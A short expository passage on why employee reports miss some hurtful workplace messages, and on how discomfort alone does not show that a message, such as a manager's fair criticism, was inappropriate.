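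Reports would still miss most office gossip, because its target never sees it. They would also miss some remarks from a boss who could guess who complained. People also forget hurtful messages, and Li and colleagues added the public datasets partly because they expected participants to have trouble recalling them all.

Discomfort also doesn't always mean that the sender did something wrong. A manager's fair criticism of an employee's work may upset the employee, and the definition that Jurgens and colleagues use would count that criticism as inappropriate because it made the listener uncomfortable. The employee's report can show that the message hurt, but the company would still need someone to decide whether the manager should have sent it.
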